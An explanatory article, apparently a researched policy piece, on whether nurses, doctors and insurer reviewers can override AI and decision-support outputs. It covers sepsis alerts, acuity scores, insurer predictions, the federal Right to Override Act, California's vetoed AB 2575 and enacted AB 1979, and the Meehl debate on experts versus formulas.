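# Can clinicians override an AI recommendation? Override rights, human review and appeals in hospitals and health insurance

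## What it means to override an AI recommendation

In health care, an override is a staff member's decision to replace or act against a software tool's output in a particular case. Some tools warn that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Others estimate how much nursing a ward will need, or how many days of rehabilitation an insurer should expect to pay for. Software that gives a prediction, classification or recommendation to people caring for a patient is usually called a clinical decision support system.

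Some of these tools use machine learning to derive patterns from past patient records. Others apply fixed rules that people wrote, such as a blood-pressure threshold. Someone who disagrees with the output faces much the same problem either way. The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill from U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, covers both kinds of tool and defines an override as "making a decision contrary to such output".

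That definition may cover a doctor who closes a pop-up warning or a nurse who withholds a treatment, but it does not settle whether the number in the patient's record has to change. The oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, found in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. In hospitals and insurance companies, "override" covers at least five powers, and a person can easily hold one without the others.

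### Five powers

Dismissing an alert is the lightest form of override. The person who sees the alert, most often a doctor or other prescriber, can usually dismiss it, and the electronic health record stores any reason they pick from a short list and any comment they type. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a fixed-rule alert that urged primary care doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. It fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6 percent), most often giving the reason that they would repeat the measurement. In another 14.6 percent of cases they chose "remind me next visit", which required no justification. Some typed comments would help people fix the alert, such as a note that the patient had already had a severe reaction to the drug. Records from two Saudi hospitals were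 much less informative. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), staff selected no reason for 37.7 percent of the medication alerts they overrode, and 68 percent of the few typed comments were nonsense, such as one letter repeated.

Dismissing an alert is different from acting against its recommendation. In the trial of the kidney alert, doctors placed orders in line with the recommendation in 49.9 percent of cases where they saw the alert and 34.6 percent where they did not. Some doctors evidently dismissed the alert and then did roughly what it recommended. The power to act against a recommendation belongs to whoever is licensed to order or give the treatment. Overrides show up in orders and clinical notes, often with no link to the tool, so researchers have to identify them by comparing what the software recommended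 with what the clinician ordered.

A third power is changing the stored score, which other people and programs also use. The clearest case is the acuity score, a number for how much nursing care a patient needs, which hospitals often use to set staffing. At UMass Memorial (2016), nurses could adjust the acuity score as often as the patient's condition warranted. Charge nurses, who run the shift, reviewed the scores with the staff nurses, and a "shift verified" checkbox showed managers whether the review had happened. The adjusted score served as the written justification for changing the staffing. However, in a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United, 40 percent of nurses in facilities that score patients' likely outcomes, complications or discharge said they could not modify the scores.

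Someone who cannot change a score directly may still be able to change it by updating the chart and letting the tool run again. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the same union's magazine, describes acuity software that analyses nurses' charting every four to five hours and predicts staffing for the next shift. A nurse too busy to chart in real time can raise a low score by catching up, but only for work that the software counts. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse at Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco, told Hwang that she teaches patients from admission onwards, but the system counts the teaching only once a discharge is under way. When a nurse raises a score by catching up, the record contains the fuller chart and the new score, but no indication that anyone disagreed with the old one.

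The remaining power is to ask someone else to change the result. Nearly everyone can do this, but the other person then makes the decision. A formal appeal leaves a file with dates and a written answer, while an informal conversation may leave no record.

The health record system automatically keeps an audit log. In the logs used in *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover* (2026), each entry recorded the time, the user, the patient and the action. A hospital can therefore often use the log to find out who clicked what and when, but not why.

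### From advice to binding decision

How much each power is worth depends on how firmly the output binds. The tools fall roughly along this scale, from loosest to tightest:

| Type of output | What a person who disagrees has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | A score that a charge nurse may consider when assigning patients |
| Soft stop | Acknowledge or dismiss a warning | A reminder to treat high blood pressure |
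| Hard stop | Change the order, or get someone else to release it | A dangerous prescription that needs a call to a pharmacist |
| Output that needs permission to depart from | Win the consent of a supervisor or doctor | A sepsis protocol that a nurse may not leave alone |
| Output that is legally the decision | Correct the inputs or appeal | An Australian care-assessment tool whose result assessors cannot change |

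A soft stop is a warning the user can dismiss, while a hard stop blocks the action unless someone else permits it or the order changes. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop likewise usually requires only an acknowledgement, while a hard stop may require a consultation with a pharmacist or medical specialist. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Samal and colleagues called their kidney alert a hard stop because doctors had to respond before continuing, but any doctor could override it alone by picking a reason, which makes it a soft stop under these definitions.

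A tool's place on the scale depends partly on how managers use it. Clairvia, a commercial acuity system, is close to pure advice in Children's Minnesota's *Clairvia Go Live Charge Nurse Handbook*. Charge nurses there treat the score as one consideration among several when they assign patients, and a separate staffing matrix determines how many nurses work the shift. Clairvia was much more binding at Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles, where nurses told Hwang that managers cited its figures when they cut the hours of resource nurses, the staff who help wherever a unit is busiest.

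Permission rules also come from the employer more often than from the software. A program may let a nurse dismiss an alert even when hospital policy forbids the nurse to go against it. When Markey presented his bill, he described nurses who need permission before they can override decision software, MeriTalk reported.

### A nurse doubts a sepsis alert

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. The hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart noticed the woman's dialysis catheter and warned that, because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, but he refused. A physician who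 overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart could refuse to follow the recommendation, though only through open defiance, and he could not order the alternative. He got the plan changed partly by luck, because the physician happened to be within earshot. Whether a nurse in this position can dismiss the alert depends on the system. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a machine-learning sepsis tool called TREWS in which nurses have their own assessment section, while "providers", chiefly physicians, confirm the sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. Only providers can place orders. A nurse would not normally be able to type in a lower risk score. Charting the catheter or new vital signs might change the score, if the model takes them into account, but a patient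 with collapsing blood pressure cannot wait long for a recalculation. The dopamine order would record the physician's decision, but Hart's refusal might not be recorded unless somebody wrote a note.

Other nurses have less freedom, because their hospital's rules let them request an override but not make one themselves. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it failed to account for her patient's leukaemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the alert had fired. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* reports that nurses there needed a doctor's approval to depart from the model.

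Ignoring an acuity score at the bedside doesn't change its effect on staffing, a limit that is easy to miss. A nurse who thinks a score is too low can spend an extra hour with the patient, and nobody will object. But these systems rate the care each patient needs and add up the ratings to get the ward's total demand, as *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (2025) explains. The low score still counts toward that total, so the next shift can be short-handed. In California, the link to staffing is set by regulation. The California Code of Regulations' *Patient Classification System* entry defines such a system as a method for establishing staffing requirements by unit, patient and shift.

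A hospital's assurance that its staff remain in charge can be true without addressing nurses' complaint that they can't change an AI score. Kaiser Permanente told Healthcare Brew that its AI tools do not make medical decisions. Kaiser Permanente's *Enhancing care precision with EPIC Validation leadership* explains that acuity scoring guides staffing decisions, and that nurses on several units check the system against three patients per shift during an annual validation. These checks may improve the tool over time, but they don't let a nurse change a patient's current score. The Keck nurses wanted that power. Their old system had let them add reasons for a higher acuity rating, and when Clairvia replaced it, they demanded to bargain. Management eventually issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on the hours of care needed.

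### A doctor disputes an insurer's prediction

Utilisation management is an insurer's review of whether care is medically necessary and will be paid for. Its best-known form is prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment. In the United States, the process typically begins when the treating doctor's office sends a request with the diagnosis and supporting records. Software or a staff member compares the request with the plan's coverage criteria, and clear matches may be approved without further review. A nurse reviews the remaining requests, approves those that meet the criteria and passes doubtful cases to a physician reviewer, who can approve the care or issue an adverse determination, a decision to deny, shorten or reduce it. The treating doctor can often ask for a "peer-to-peer" telephone call with the reviewer, and the patient can appeal. For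 a stay in a rehabilitation facility, the insurer commonly approves a block of days and reviews the case again before they run out.

Suppose an 80-year-old recovering from a stroke has a Medicare Advantage plan, a private insurance plan that provides US Medicare benefits for older and disabled people. The insurer's software (nH Predict is the best-known product of this type) predicts a 14-day stay, but the rehabilitation doctor thinks the patient needs 21 days.

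The doctor has no alert to dismiss, because the prediction sits in the insurer's system, where the doctor cannot edit it. The patient can stay in the bed despite the prediction, but the insurer may stop paying on day 15, leaving the family or the facility with the bill. New therapy notes might change the inputs, but the insurer decides whether to rerun the tool. The remaining option is to ask the insurer to change its decision, through the telephone call or an appeal, and these requests are well documented. The overturn rate calculated from these records is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. Because many patients never appeal, it does not measure the share of all decisions that are wrong.

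The insurer's reviewer is the one who can fully override the software, because the reviewer can grant the extra week whatever it predicted. The Senate bill includes staff who make prior authorisation decisions for health plans among the professionals it covers. Unlike a bedside nurse, the reviewer works for the insurer or its contractor and has usually never met the patient. A wrong approval costs the insurer money. A wrong denial mostly affects the patient, who goes without care or pays for it, and the doctor and facility, who must manage the consequences. A wrong decision at the bedside also harms the patient, but the clinician who made it is present and will probably have to answer for it.

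Opacity makes trouble in both settings, though I would not expect equal trouble.

 

A clinician at the bedside can check an unexplained output against the patient's condition. The 20 doctors and nurses whom Henry and colleagues interviewed did not fully understand how TREWS worked, and most did not think that understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They could examine the patient, and the developers had set the tool to wait for a measurable sign of organ trouble before sending an alert. The interviews covered only one hospital, where the tool was unusually well liked. Beebe had more trouble with BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis Health piloted for about a year. Its alerts flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics, so she often followed up alarms and found no problem.

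Contestability is the ability of the affected person, or someone acting for them, to learn the grounds for an output and have it reconsidered. It is missing when the rehabilitation doctor can examine the stroke patient every day and still not know why the software produced a figure of 14 days. Anyone who appeals then has to guess which reasons to answer. An insurer's reviewer who sees only the number is in a worse position than the doctor, because the reviewer has no explanation and cannot examine the patient.

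### Four positions on the last word

Supporters of a protected right to override want the law to let clinicians depart from a tool's output when their judgement requires it, without punishment from their employer. Those who would limit overrides argue that people often reject sound advice for poor reasons, and that hospitals should make some outputs harder to set aside. Advocates of a mandatory human decision want a person to review or approve an output before it takes effect (a "human in the loop"), above all when an insurer is about to deny care. Sceptics of human oversight say a reviewer alone does not protect patients, because of time pressure, employers' incentives and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong). They put more weight on testing the tools and giving patients a way to contest the results.

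## The case for a protected right to override

Decision software relies on what somebody has charted or a sensor has recorded, and a clinician in the room can often see more. Adam Hart saw the dialysis catheter, and Melissa Beebe knew that the sepsis alert had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. Supporters of a protected right to override base their argument on cases like these. The argument holds even if the software is usually right, as long as it is sometimes wrong in a way that the person at the bedside can recognise first.

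Supporters also argue that if the law holds clinicians answerable for a decision, an employer should not be able to take that decision away by buying a program and ordering them to follow it. A nurse or doctor holds a personal licence, owes the patient a professional standard of care, and may face a lawsuit or a licensing board if the patient is harmed. Clinicians cannot count on the software's recommendation to protect them from blame. A 2023 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, cited in legislative analyses collected by the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters, found that no US court had yet considered liability for injuries caused by relying on AI-generated information.

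The California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, told legislators that hospitals choose the AI tools and require staff to rely on them, yet clinicians often bear the consequences when the tools fail. The union also complained that employers disclose little about what data a tool uses or where it is weak, so nurses cannot judge how far to trust it. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the same legislation, argued that workers who disregard a recommendation have few protections.

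The nurses' unions do not ask hospitals to give up the software. The California association told legislators that it supports tested and regulated technology, as long as it does not override professional judgement or justify unsafe staffing. National Nurses United's Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights on AI lists the exercise of professional judgement as a right, alongside safety, privacy and transparency. In early September 2026, members of the California association picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026).

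Nurses are the main advocates of a legal right to override AI without punishment. Physicians' organisations agree more with the reasons for it than with the right itself. The American Medical Association's 2023 principles, as California Senate staff summarised them, call for hospitals to disclose and document AI that affects care, and for patients to be able to request a further review by a licensed clinician. They also bar AI from creating records on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review. None of these measures would protect every worker who overrides a tool from discipline. When California legislators proposed such protection, the California Medical Association opposed it, although the state's Osteopathic Medical Board supported it.

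I find the argument from responsibility stronger than the argument from information. Clinicians who see something the software missed may still misjudge what it means, so the information argument depends on how often overrides are right. The responsibility argument would hold even if the software were more accurate than clinicians on average, because it would still be unfair to blame people for decisions they could not control. But hospitals are also responsible for patients, and a hospital that can be sued over a nurse's bad override will want some power to prevent the next one. The hardest problem in drafting these bills is deciding how much of that power to leave to hospitals.

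### The federal Right to Override Act

U.S. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. The bill would impose duties on any employer of health professionals, including health plans, that uses decision software.

The bill's central duty is to adopt a policy on overrides and follow it. The policy must ensure that the software's output does not replace the independent judgement of a professional acting within their scope of practice (the work their licence allows). It must also let that professional override an output "in a timely manner" if, in their judgement at the time, an override is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. How the patient fares afterwards does not affect this right. A rule that made a nurse wait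 for a supervisor while a patient deteriorated would probably breach the timeliness requirement, though the bill sets no time limit.

The reference to the law expressly includes civil rights law. The California analyses describe an algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier. A clinician who recognised that pattern could have both a legal and a medical reason to override the score.

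Employers would also have to tell staff that the software is in use and that they can override it. Training would cover how to use and override each tool, when to override it, how developers built it and where it may be biased. Staff and their representatives would have a way to report outputs they often have to override.

Each employer would set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members of any union that represents the professionals. The committee would advise on policy, meet at least quarterly and report problems. Management would have to review its findings but would not have to act on them, so unions could not use the committee to veto a tool.

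The most unusual clause covers override data, which the bill defines as any data, including audit logs, on whether people followed or departed from an output. An employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing this data about a named professional or a group small enough to identify its members. This would make it harder for a manager to circulate a ranking of nurses by how often they dismiss alerts. The bill makes exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or other violations of law, and the employer could still review how the software performs. However, the bill does not define "sharing". If the term covers a quality officer passing one doctor's record to a department head, the clause would protect clinicians who dismiss every output as well as those who override carefully.

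The bill also prohibits punishing professionals for overriding an output in line with these rules. Punishment includes dismissal, a heavier schedule, a poor performance review and the loss of a doctor's right to admit patients to the hospital. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill borrows the burden of proof from a federal aviation whistleblower law. The worker must show that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

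The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. Workers could also sue, even if they had signed an arbitration agreement, and a court could award up to triple damages and temporarily reinstate them while the case continued. They could recover a further $5,000 to $20,000 in statutory damages for each override an employer punished, without having to prove financial loss. The Department of Health and Human Services would separately enforce the rules on policies, training and committees.

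None of this would protect a clinician from a malpractice claim over the override itself. That limit fits the argument from responsibility, because the clinician gets the authority to override and remains answerable for how they use it. The bill's clause on punishment covers only overrides, so it would not protect a nurse who carries out a bad recommendation because her employer expects it.

The bill would protect a refusal to give fluids, like Hart's, as long as it fell within a nurse's scope of practice. He still could not have ordered the dopamine. A nurse who disagrees with an acuity score would gain less, because the bill protects decisions that go against an AI output, and someone else usually makes the staffing decision. The doctor who disputes an insurer's 14-day prediction would gain least. The bill would protect an insurer's reviewer who departed from the prediction, but it would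 not require the insurer to accept the treating doctor's judgement.

### California's AB 2575

California's legislature went further than Congress by passing a bill, AB 2575, which Assemblymember Liz Ortega wrote and the two union bodies sponsored. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the enrolled text, the final version that went to the governor in September 2026.

AB 2575's employment provisions begin by declaring that workers who provide direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgement within their scope of practice. The enforceable provision that follows prohibits employers from retaliating or discriminating against such a worker "based solely on" a decision to override or rely on a clinical decision support system's output. Unlike the federal bill, AB 2575 also covers workers who follow the software.

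The word "solely" makes a claim harder to win under AB 2575 than under the federal bill. Suppose a hospital suspends a nurse after she overrides a sepsis alert, and in its letter it also cites an argument with the charge nurse and two late chart entries. Under the federal bill, she would have to show that the override contributed to the suspension. Under AB 2575, the hospital could defeat her claim by showing that the argument or the late charting was also a real reason for the suspension.

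The bill also listed duties that it left in place. Workers would still have had to:

- meet the standard of care and stay within their scope of practice;
- exercise independent judgement;
- obey the state's rules on discrimination by licensed professionals and on nursing care;
- follow medical staff bylaws and the employer's written policies.

Because workers had a duty to follow written policies, a hospital could have defeated the protection by writing a policy that required nurses to follow every alert. The drafters prevented this by excluding from that duty any policy requiring workers "to accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding" an output. The exclusion was aimed at rules like the one Beebe faced in Sacramento. A hospital might still have argued that its protocol required prompt treatment of suspected sepsis, whether a person or software had flagged it.

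A worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law. The commissioner could have investigated, ordered temporary relief and issued citations. The commissioner could also have considered an employer's other reasons for the discipline, including an alleged breach of the remaining duties, without having to rule on whether the breach occurred.

Both sides described the bill as stronger than it was. National Nurses United said it affirmed a right to override unsafe outputs without fear of retaliation. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* objected that it would have barred hospitals from acting against a worker even when a patient was harmed. But the enrolled version gave no one new authority to override. It limited one kind of punishment for using whatever authority a worker's licence already conferred. Hospitals could still have disciplined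 someone for falling below the standard of care, though they could reasonably worry about having to prove that this was their real reason.

### The superseding-cause clause

A right to override can be used against the clinicians who hold it. If a nurse can reject an AI output, a lawyer for the software company can argue that she should have rejected it. The other half of AB 2575 addressed that argument.

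In American injury law, a superseding cause is a later event that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's wrongdoing and the harm, releasing the defendant from liability. If a program wrongly rates a septic patient as low risk, a busy nurse accepts the rating, and the patient dies, the family might sue the developer and the hospital. Each could argue that the nurse's failure to override was a superseding cause of the death. If a court agreed, they would owe nothing for their own part in it.

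California law already prevents defendants from arguing that they are not to blame because an AI acted autonomously. AB 2575 would also have prevented anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" the system from shifting all the blame to the person using it.

The clause would not have made defendants automatically liable. A defendant could still have argued that the software did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that it had taken reasonable precautions, such as clear warnings about the tool's limits. It could also have presented evidence of comparative fault, which lets a court divide responsibility between several parties. In the example, a jury might have assigned 30 percent of the fault to the nurse and 70 percent to the developer and hospital. The clause would have barred only the argument that a clinician's failure to override the tool removes everyone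 else's responsibility. Developers could still have cited the clinician's judgement, although technology companies complained that the clause would prevent them from doing so at all.

The clause also did not apply to professional negligence suits against individual licensed clinicians who provide direct care, so AB 2575, like the federal bill, left them open to malpractice claims. I think this clause was at least as valuable to nurses as the one on retaliation, because it covered the outputs they fail to question as well as the ones they reject. In a busy hospital, nurses are likely to leave many more outputs unquestioned than they reject.

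### How AB 2575 shrank

Legislators amended the bill nine times between March and August 2026. The version of 9 April was much broader than the one that reached the governor:

| Subject | 9 April version | Enrolled version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that workers may override | In a written notice to everyone who uses a tool or sees its output | None |
| Replacing judgement | Employers may not use technology to replace or limit workers' professional judgement | No such ban |
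| Protected acts | Overriding, asking to override, or complying with an output | Overriding or relying on an output |
| Link between the act and the punishment | "Based on" | "Based solely on" |
| Information about each tool | Inputs, training data, testing and known risks, with disclosure to patients as well | None |
| Tools covered | AI and tools based on clinical guidelines | AI that aids decisions on timing of care, diagnosis or treatment |

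The amendments of 23 April weakened the right itself the most. They added the word "solely", deleted the ban on replacing workers' judgement and removed the protection for requesting an override. That last change matters to nurses whose hospitals let them request an override but not make one. The enrolled text leaves it unclear whether a nurse punished only for asking would have had a claim.

The notice was still in the bill after that round. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2575* (2026) describes a disclosure telling workers they were authorised to override an output when their judgement and the standard of care required it. Ortega's own amendments of 18 June removed the notice and instead let staff request an inventory of their employer's tools and a summary of how each one worked.

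The Senate voted 18 to 10 for the bill on 28 August, three votes short of the 21 it needed. Amendments that day deleted the remaining disclosure duties, and the Senate passed the bill on 31 August with exactly 21 votes. The Assembly accepted the changes by 51 votes to 16.

Losing the notice mattered in practice. A ban on retaliation helps a nurse after her employer has punished her, and only if she knows about the ban and files a complaint. A written notice would have told her beforehand that she could refuse, and given her something to show a supervisor who said otherwise. Without the information about each tool, she would also have known less when deciding whether to refuse.

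The definition of covered tools also changed. The April definition, like the federal one, included software that applies clinical guidelines through fixed rules. The enrolled bill covered only AI systems, defined as systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, so it arguably would not have covered a simple alert with a hand-written blood-pressure threshold. It might also have excluded an acuity score used only for staffing.

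Some amendments strengthened the bill, though others weakened it. An amendment on 13 August added the Labor Commissioner's enforcement powers, and another a week later added the clause on policies that require deference.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. In his message, which appears in the Assembly's analysis of the enrolled bill, he praised the bill's aim of preserving professional judgement but gave two reasons for rejecting it.

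Newsom's first objection was that the protection was too weak. He wrote that other retaliation laws prohibit punishing someone because of a protected activity, whereas the word "solely" in this bill set a higher standard and limited what the Labor Commissioner could do. The word was added in April as one of several changes that narrowed the bill.

Newsom gave more weight to the second reason. He argued that because the protection depended on whether a worker had acted within their scope of practice, the commissioner would end up judging the standard of care without the medical expertise to do so. The drafters had tried to avoid this by excusing the commissioner from deciding whether a worker had met the remaining duties. This only partly worked, because somebody would still have had to decide whether a nurse who withheld fluids was within her "appropriate scope of practice", as the bill required.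 But that depends on whether nurses may make this kind of decision, which an agency could learn from the nursing board. It doesn't require judging whether the nurse made the decision competently, which is a matter of the standard of care.

Replacing "solely" with "because" would answer the first objection, and the federal bill, S. 2997, already uses that wording. Referring disputes about scope to the licensing boards might answer the second. S. 2997 is still open to that objection because it would leave the Department of Labor with a similar question to decide.

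Newsom did not mention the superseding-cause clause, and Azra Bihorac notes in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that Newsom's reasoning on it remains unknown. Neither of his stated objections applies to the clause, since courts, not the Labor Commissioner, would have enforced it. Legislators could reintroduce it as a separate bill without including anything he criticised.

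### What California enacted instead

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed providers can still exercise independent professional judgement when an AI system's output informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

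Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rules, summarises AB 1979 under the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call". That reading is generous, because the law does not define "reasonable steps", mention overrides or prohibit retaliation. A hospital might comply by adopting a policy that affirms clinical judgement while still requiring nurses to get a doctor's approval before departing from a protocol. The law's wording would allow a nurse to argue that judgement she cannot act on is not independent, and the hospital to answer that the doctor's judgement is enough.

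Enforcement is also poorly suited to disputes between nurses and their employers. The medical boards handle violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. A hospital that pressures nurses to accept alerts fits neither case, and AB 1979 gives those nurses no complaint procedure of their own and no claim for lost wages.

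These limits help explain why the law passed. According to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language news report, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association were neutral on it, though the medical association had opposed earlier versions until Bonta narrowed them. A hospital association spokesman agreed that clinicians should have the final say over patient care. It was also unclear whether the law would stop anything hospitals now do, because neither Bonta's office nor the nurses' association offered an example.

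Another new California law, SB 947, may give clinicians some indirect protection. According to Holland & Knight, from July 2027 it will prevent employers from disciplining or firing workers based on software output alone, and a person will have to corroborate the decision with other evidence. If a hospital's software flagged a nurse for overriding too many alerts, a manager would need more than the flag to fire her. The manager could still use the overrides themselves as evidence once someone had checked them.

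### Other states and union contracts

Like California, some other states provide by law that health professionals retain independent judgement over their patients' care when they use AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. As the California bills show, such a provision should not be counted as a right to override, because it can still leave an employer free to punish a clinician for using that judgement.

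Unions can also bargain for the right employer by employer. S. 2997 would leave collective bargaining agreements intact, so a union could negotiate stronger terms than the federal minimum. A contract can also cover matters that the bills largely omit, such as who may change an acuity score. The management memo at Keck Medicine did this by giving registered nurses the final decision on hours of care. But a memo works only while management is willing to honour it, whereas a union can usually take a breach of contract to arbitration.

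## The case for limiting overrides

A clinician who can reject a bad recommendation can also reject a good one, and supporters of limits on overrides believe this happens more often than clinicians notice. These supporters want a few recommendations to be binding unless a second person agrees to the override, and they want someone to review the other overrides afterwards. Hardly any of them want software to run a ward by itself. The oldest support for limiting overrides comes from psychology.

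### Experts and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts in their head. In the statistical method, a formula or table combines them by a fixed rule, so anyone who enters the same facts gets the same answer. Some of the formulas still used a clinician's impressions as inputs.

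Meehl found about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts with predictions by a formula, on questions such as who would finish a training course or commit another crime on parole. The formula did at least as well in every study, although many of the formulas were crude.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas clearly beat the experts in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts clearly won in 6 to 16 percent. Roughly half the studies were close to a tie. The experts' experience made no difference to the overall pattern, and they did relatively worse when they had interview data. Meehl, who favoured formulas, understated the experts' share of wins, putting it at no more than 5 percent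 in a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

A formula that is only as accurate as an expert may still be the better choice for an insurer with a million requests to sort, because it is cheaper. But a hospital already has a nurse at the bedside, so equal accuracy gives it little reason to stop her from overriding the formula.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes reviewed evidence that formulas beat expert intuition even when nobody had worked out the best weight for each fact. Giving every fact equal weight was often enough. On this account, experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them the same way each time. An experienced nurse will rightly watch a patient's blood pressure, breathing and confusion, but may weigh them differently at the end of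 a night shift. Dawes limited the claim to predicting one number from other numbers, which covers a risk score much better than a treatment plan.

### The broken leg

Meehl thought people should sometimes override a formula. In his best-known example, a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to calculate a 90 percent chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. The family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, and anyone sensible drops the prediction. The formula does not account for broken legs because they are rare and nobody in the data used to build it had one.

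In a 1957 essay, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl advised departing from a formula when the case was as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. A professor's broken leg justifies overriding a prediction about his evening because a doctor can confirm the fracture, the formula doesn't include it, and its effect on his plans is obvious. Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids nearly meets this standard, since the patient's dialysis catheter was in plain view and failing kidneys cannot easily get rid of extra fluid. A nurse's feeling that a patient "doesn't look septic" falls well short of it, even if the feeling sometimes proves right.

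Clinicians too often treat a patient as an exception, because every patient has something unusual about them and the unusual detail is more vivid than a percentage. Experience doesn't reliably correct this, because clinicians rarely learn what would have happened otherwise. A doctor who ignores an alert and sees the patient recover will probably count it as a success, although the patient might have recovered faster with the treatment the alert recommended. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl discussed studies in which experts saw a formula's prediction and could change it. The experts generally did worse than the formula alone, because their bad changes outnumbered the good ones.

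A hypothetical example shows how overrides can reduce accuracy. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 percent of patients. A team overrides it 100 times, each time believing it has found a "broken leg", a fact the tool missed that makes its answer wrong. Only 10 of these are real, and in those cases the override corrects a mistake. In the other 90, the tool was right about 72 times and wrong about 18, so reversing its answers makes only 18 of them correct. The team ends up with about 28 correct answers, compared with 72 for the tool alone. To break even, it would need about 38 real broken legs in every 100 overrides.

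The example treats every error as equally bad, which is seldom true in a hospital. Designers often deliberately make a sepsis alert fire too readily, because a missed case can kill and a false alarm mostly wastes time. If only 15 of 100 alerts are correct, a nurse who dismissed all of them would be right 85 times and might still lose several patients. Neither a high override rate nor a high share of correct overrides therefore shows how careful staff are.

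### Like patients, like care

An override that helps one patient can be unfair to another. A fixed formula gives two patients with the same recorded facts the same result. If staff can change results, the outcome depends partly on who is on duty, because some assessors are stricter than others and patients cannot choose their assessor.

These differences can be much larger than managers expect. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives typically guess that two underwriters will differ by about 10 percent, but the typical gap was 55 percent. Like pricing a policy, assessing a patient requires a trained person to turn a messy file into a number, though the two tasks differ in other ways.

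Discretion also rewards persistence. A daughter who calls every day and knows which words to use may get her father more hours of care than an equally frail neighbour who has nobody to call for him. If the budget is fixed, those extra hours leave fewer for other people. The same problem can arise when two wards share a small pool of spare nurses. If the charge nurses on one ward raise their acuity scores whenever they feel stretched, while those on the other stick to the definitions, the first ward will get the extra nurse. Managers who resist letting nurses edit scores may be trying to save money, but they may also be trying to prevent this.

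A written rule is also easier to check. The algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for medical need consistently underestimated the needs of Black patients, so researchers could find the fault and trace its cause. Prejudice spread across thousands of individual decisions is much harder to find.

But that algorithm was also perfectly consistent, and consistency is fair only if the recorded facts capture what patients need. Banning overrides doesn't remove discretion either, because somebody still decides whether a patient who can wash with difficulty counts as "needing help". A sympathetic assessor who cannot change the result may exaggerate the patient's needs instead, which a supervisor will find harder to spot than an open override.

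The consistency argument is strongest when many people compete for a shared budget and a short set of questions covers most of what matters. Australia's government used this argument when it stopped aged-care assessors from changing their tool's results. The argument is much weaker for a sepsis alert, because withholding fluids from a patient who would be harmed by them does not deprive other patients of care.

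### The hospitals' case against AB 2575

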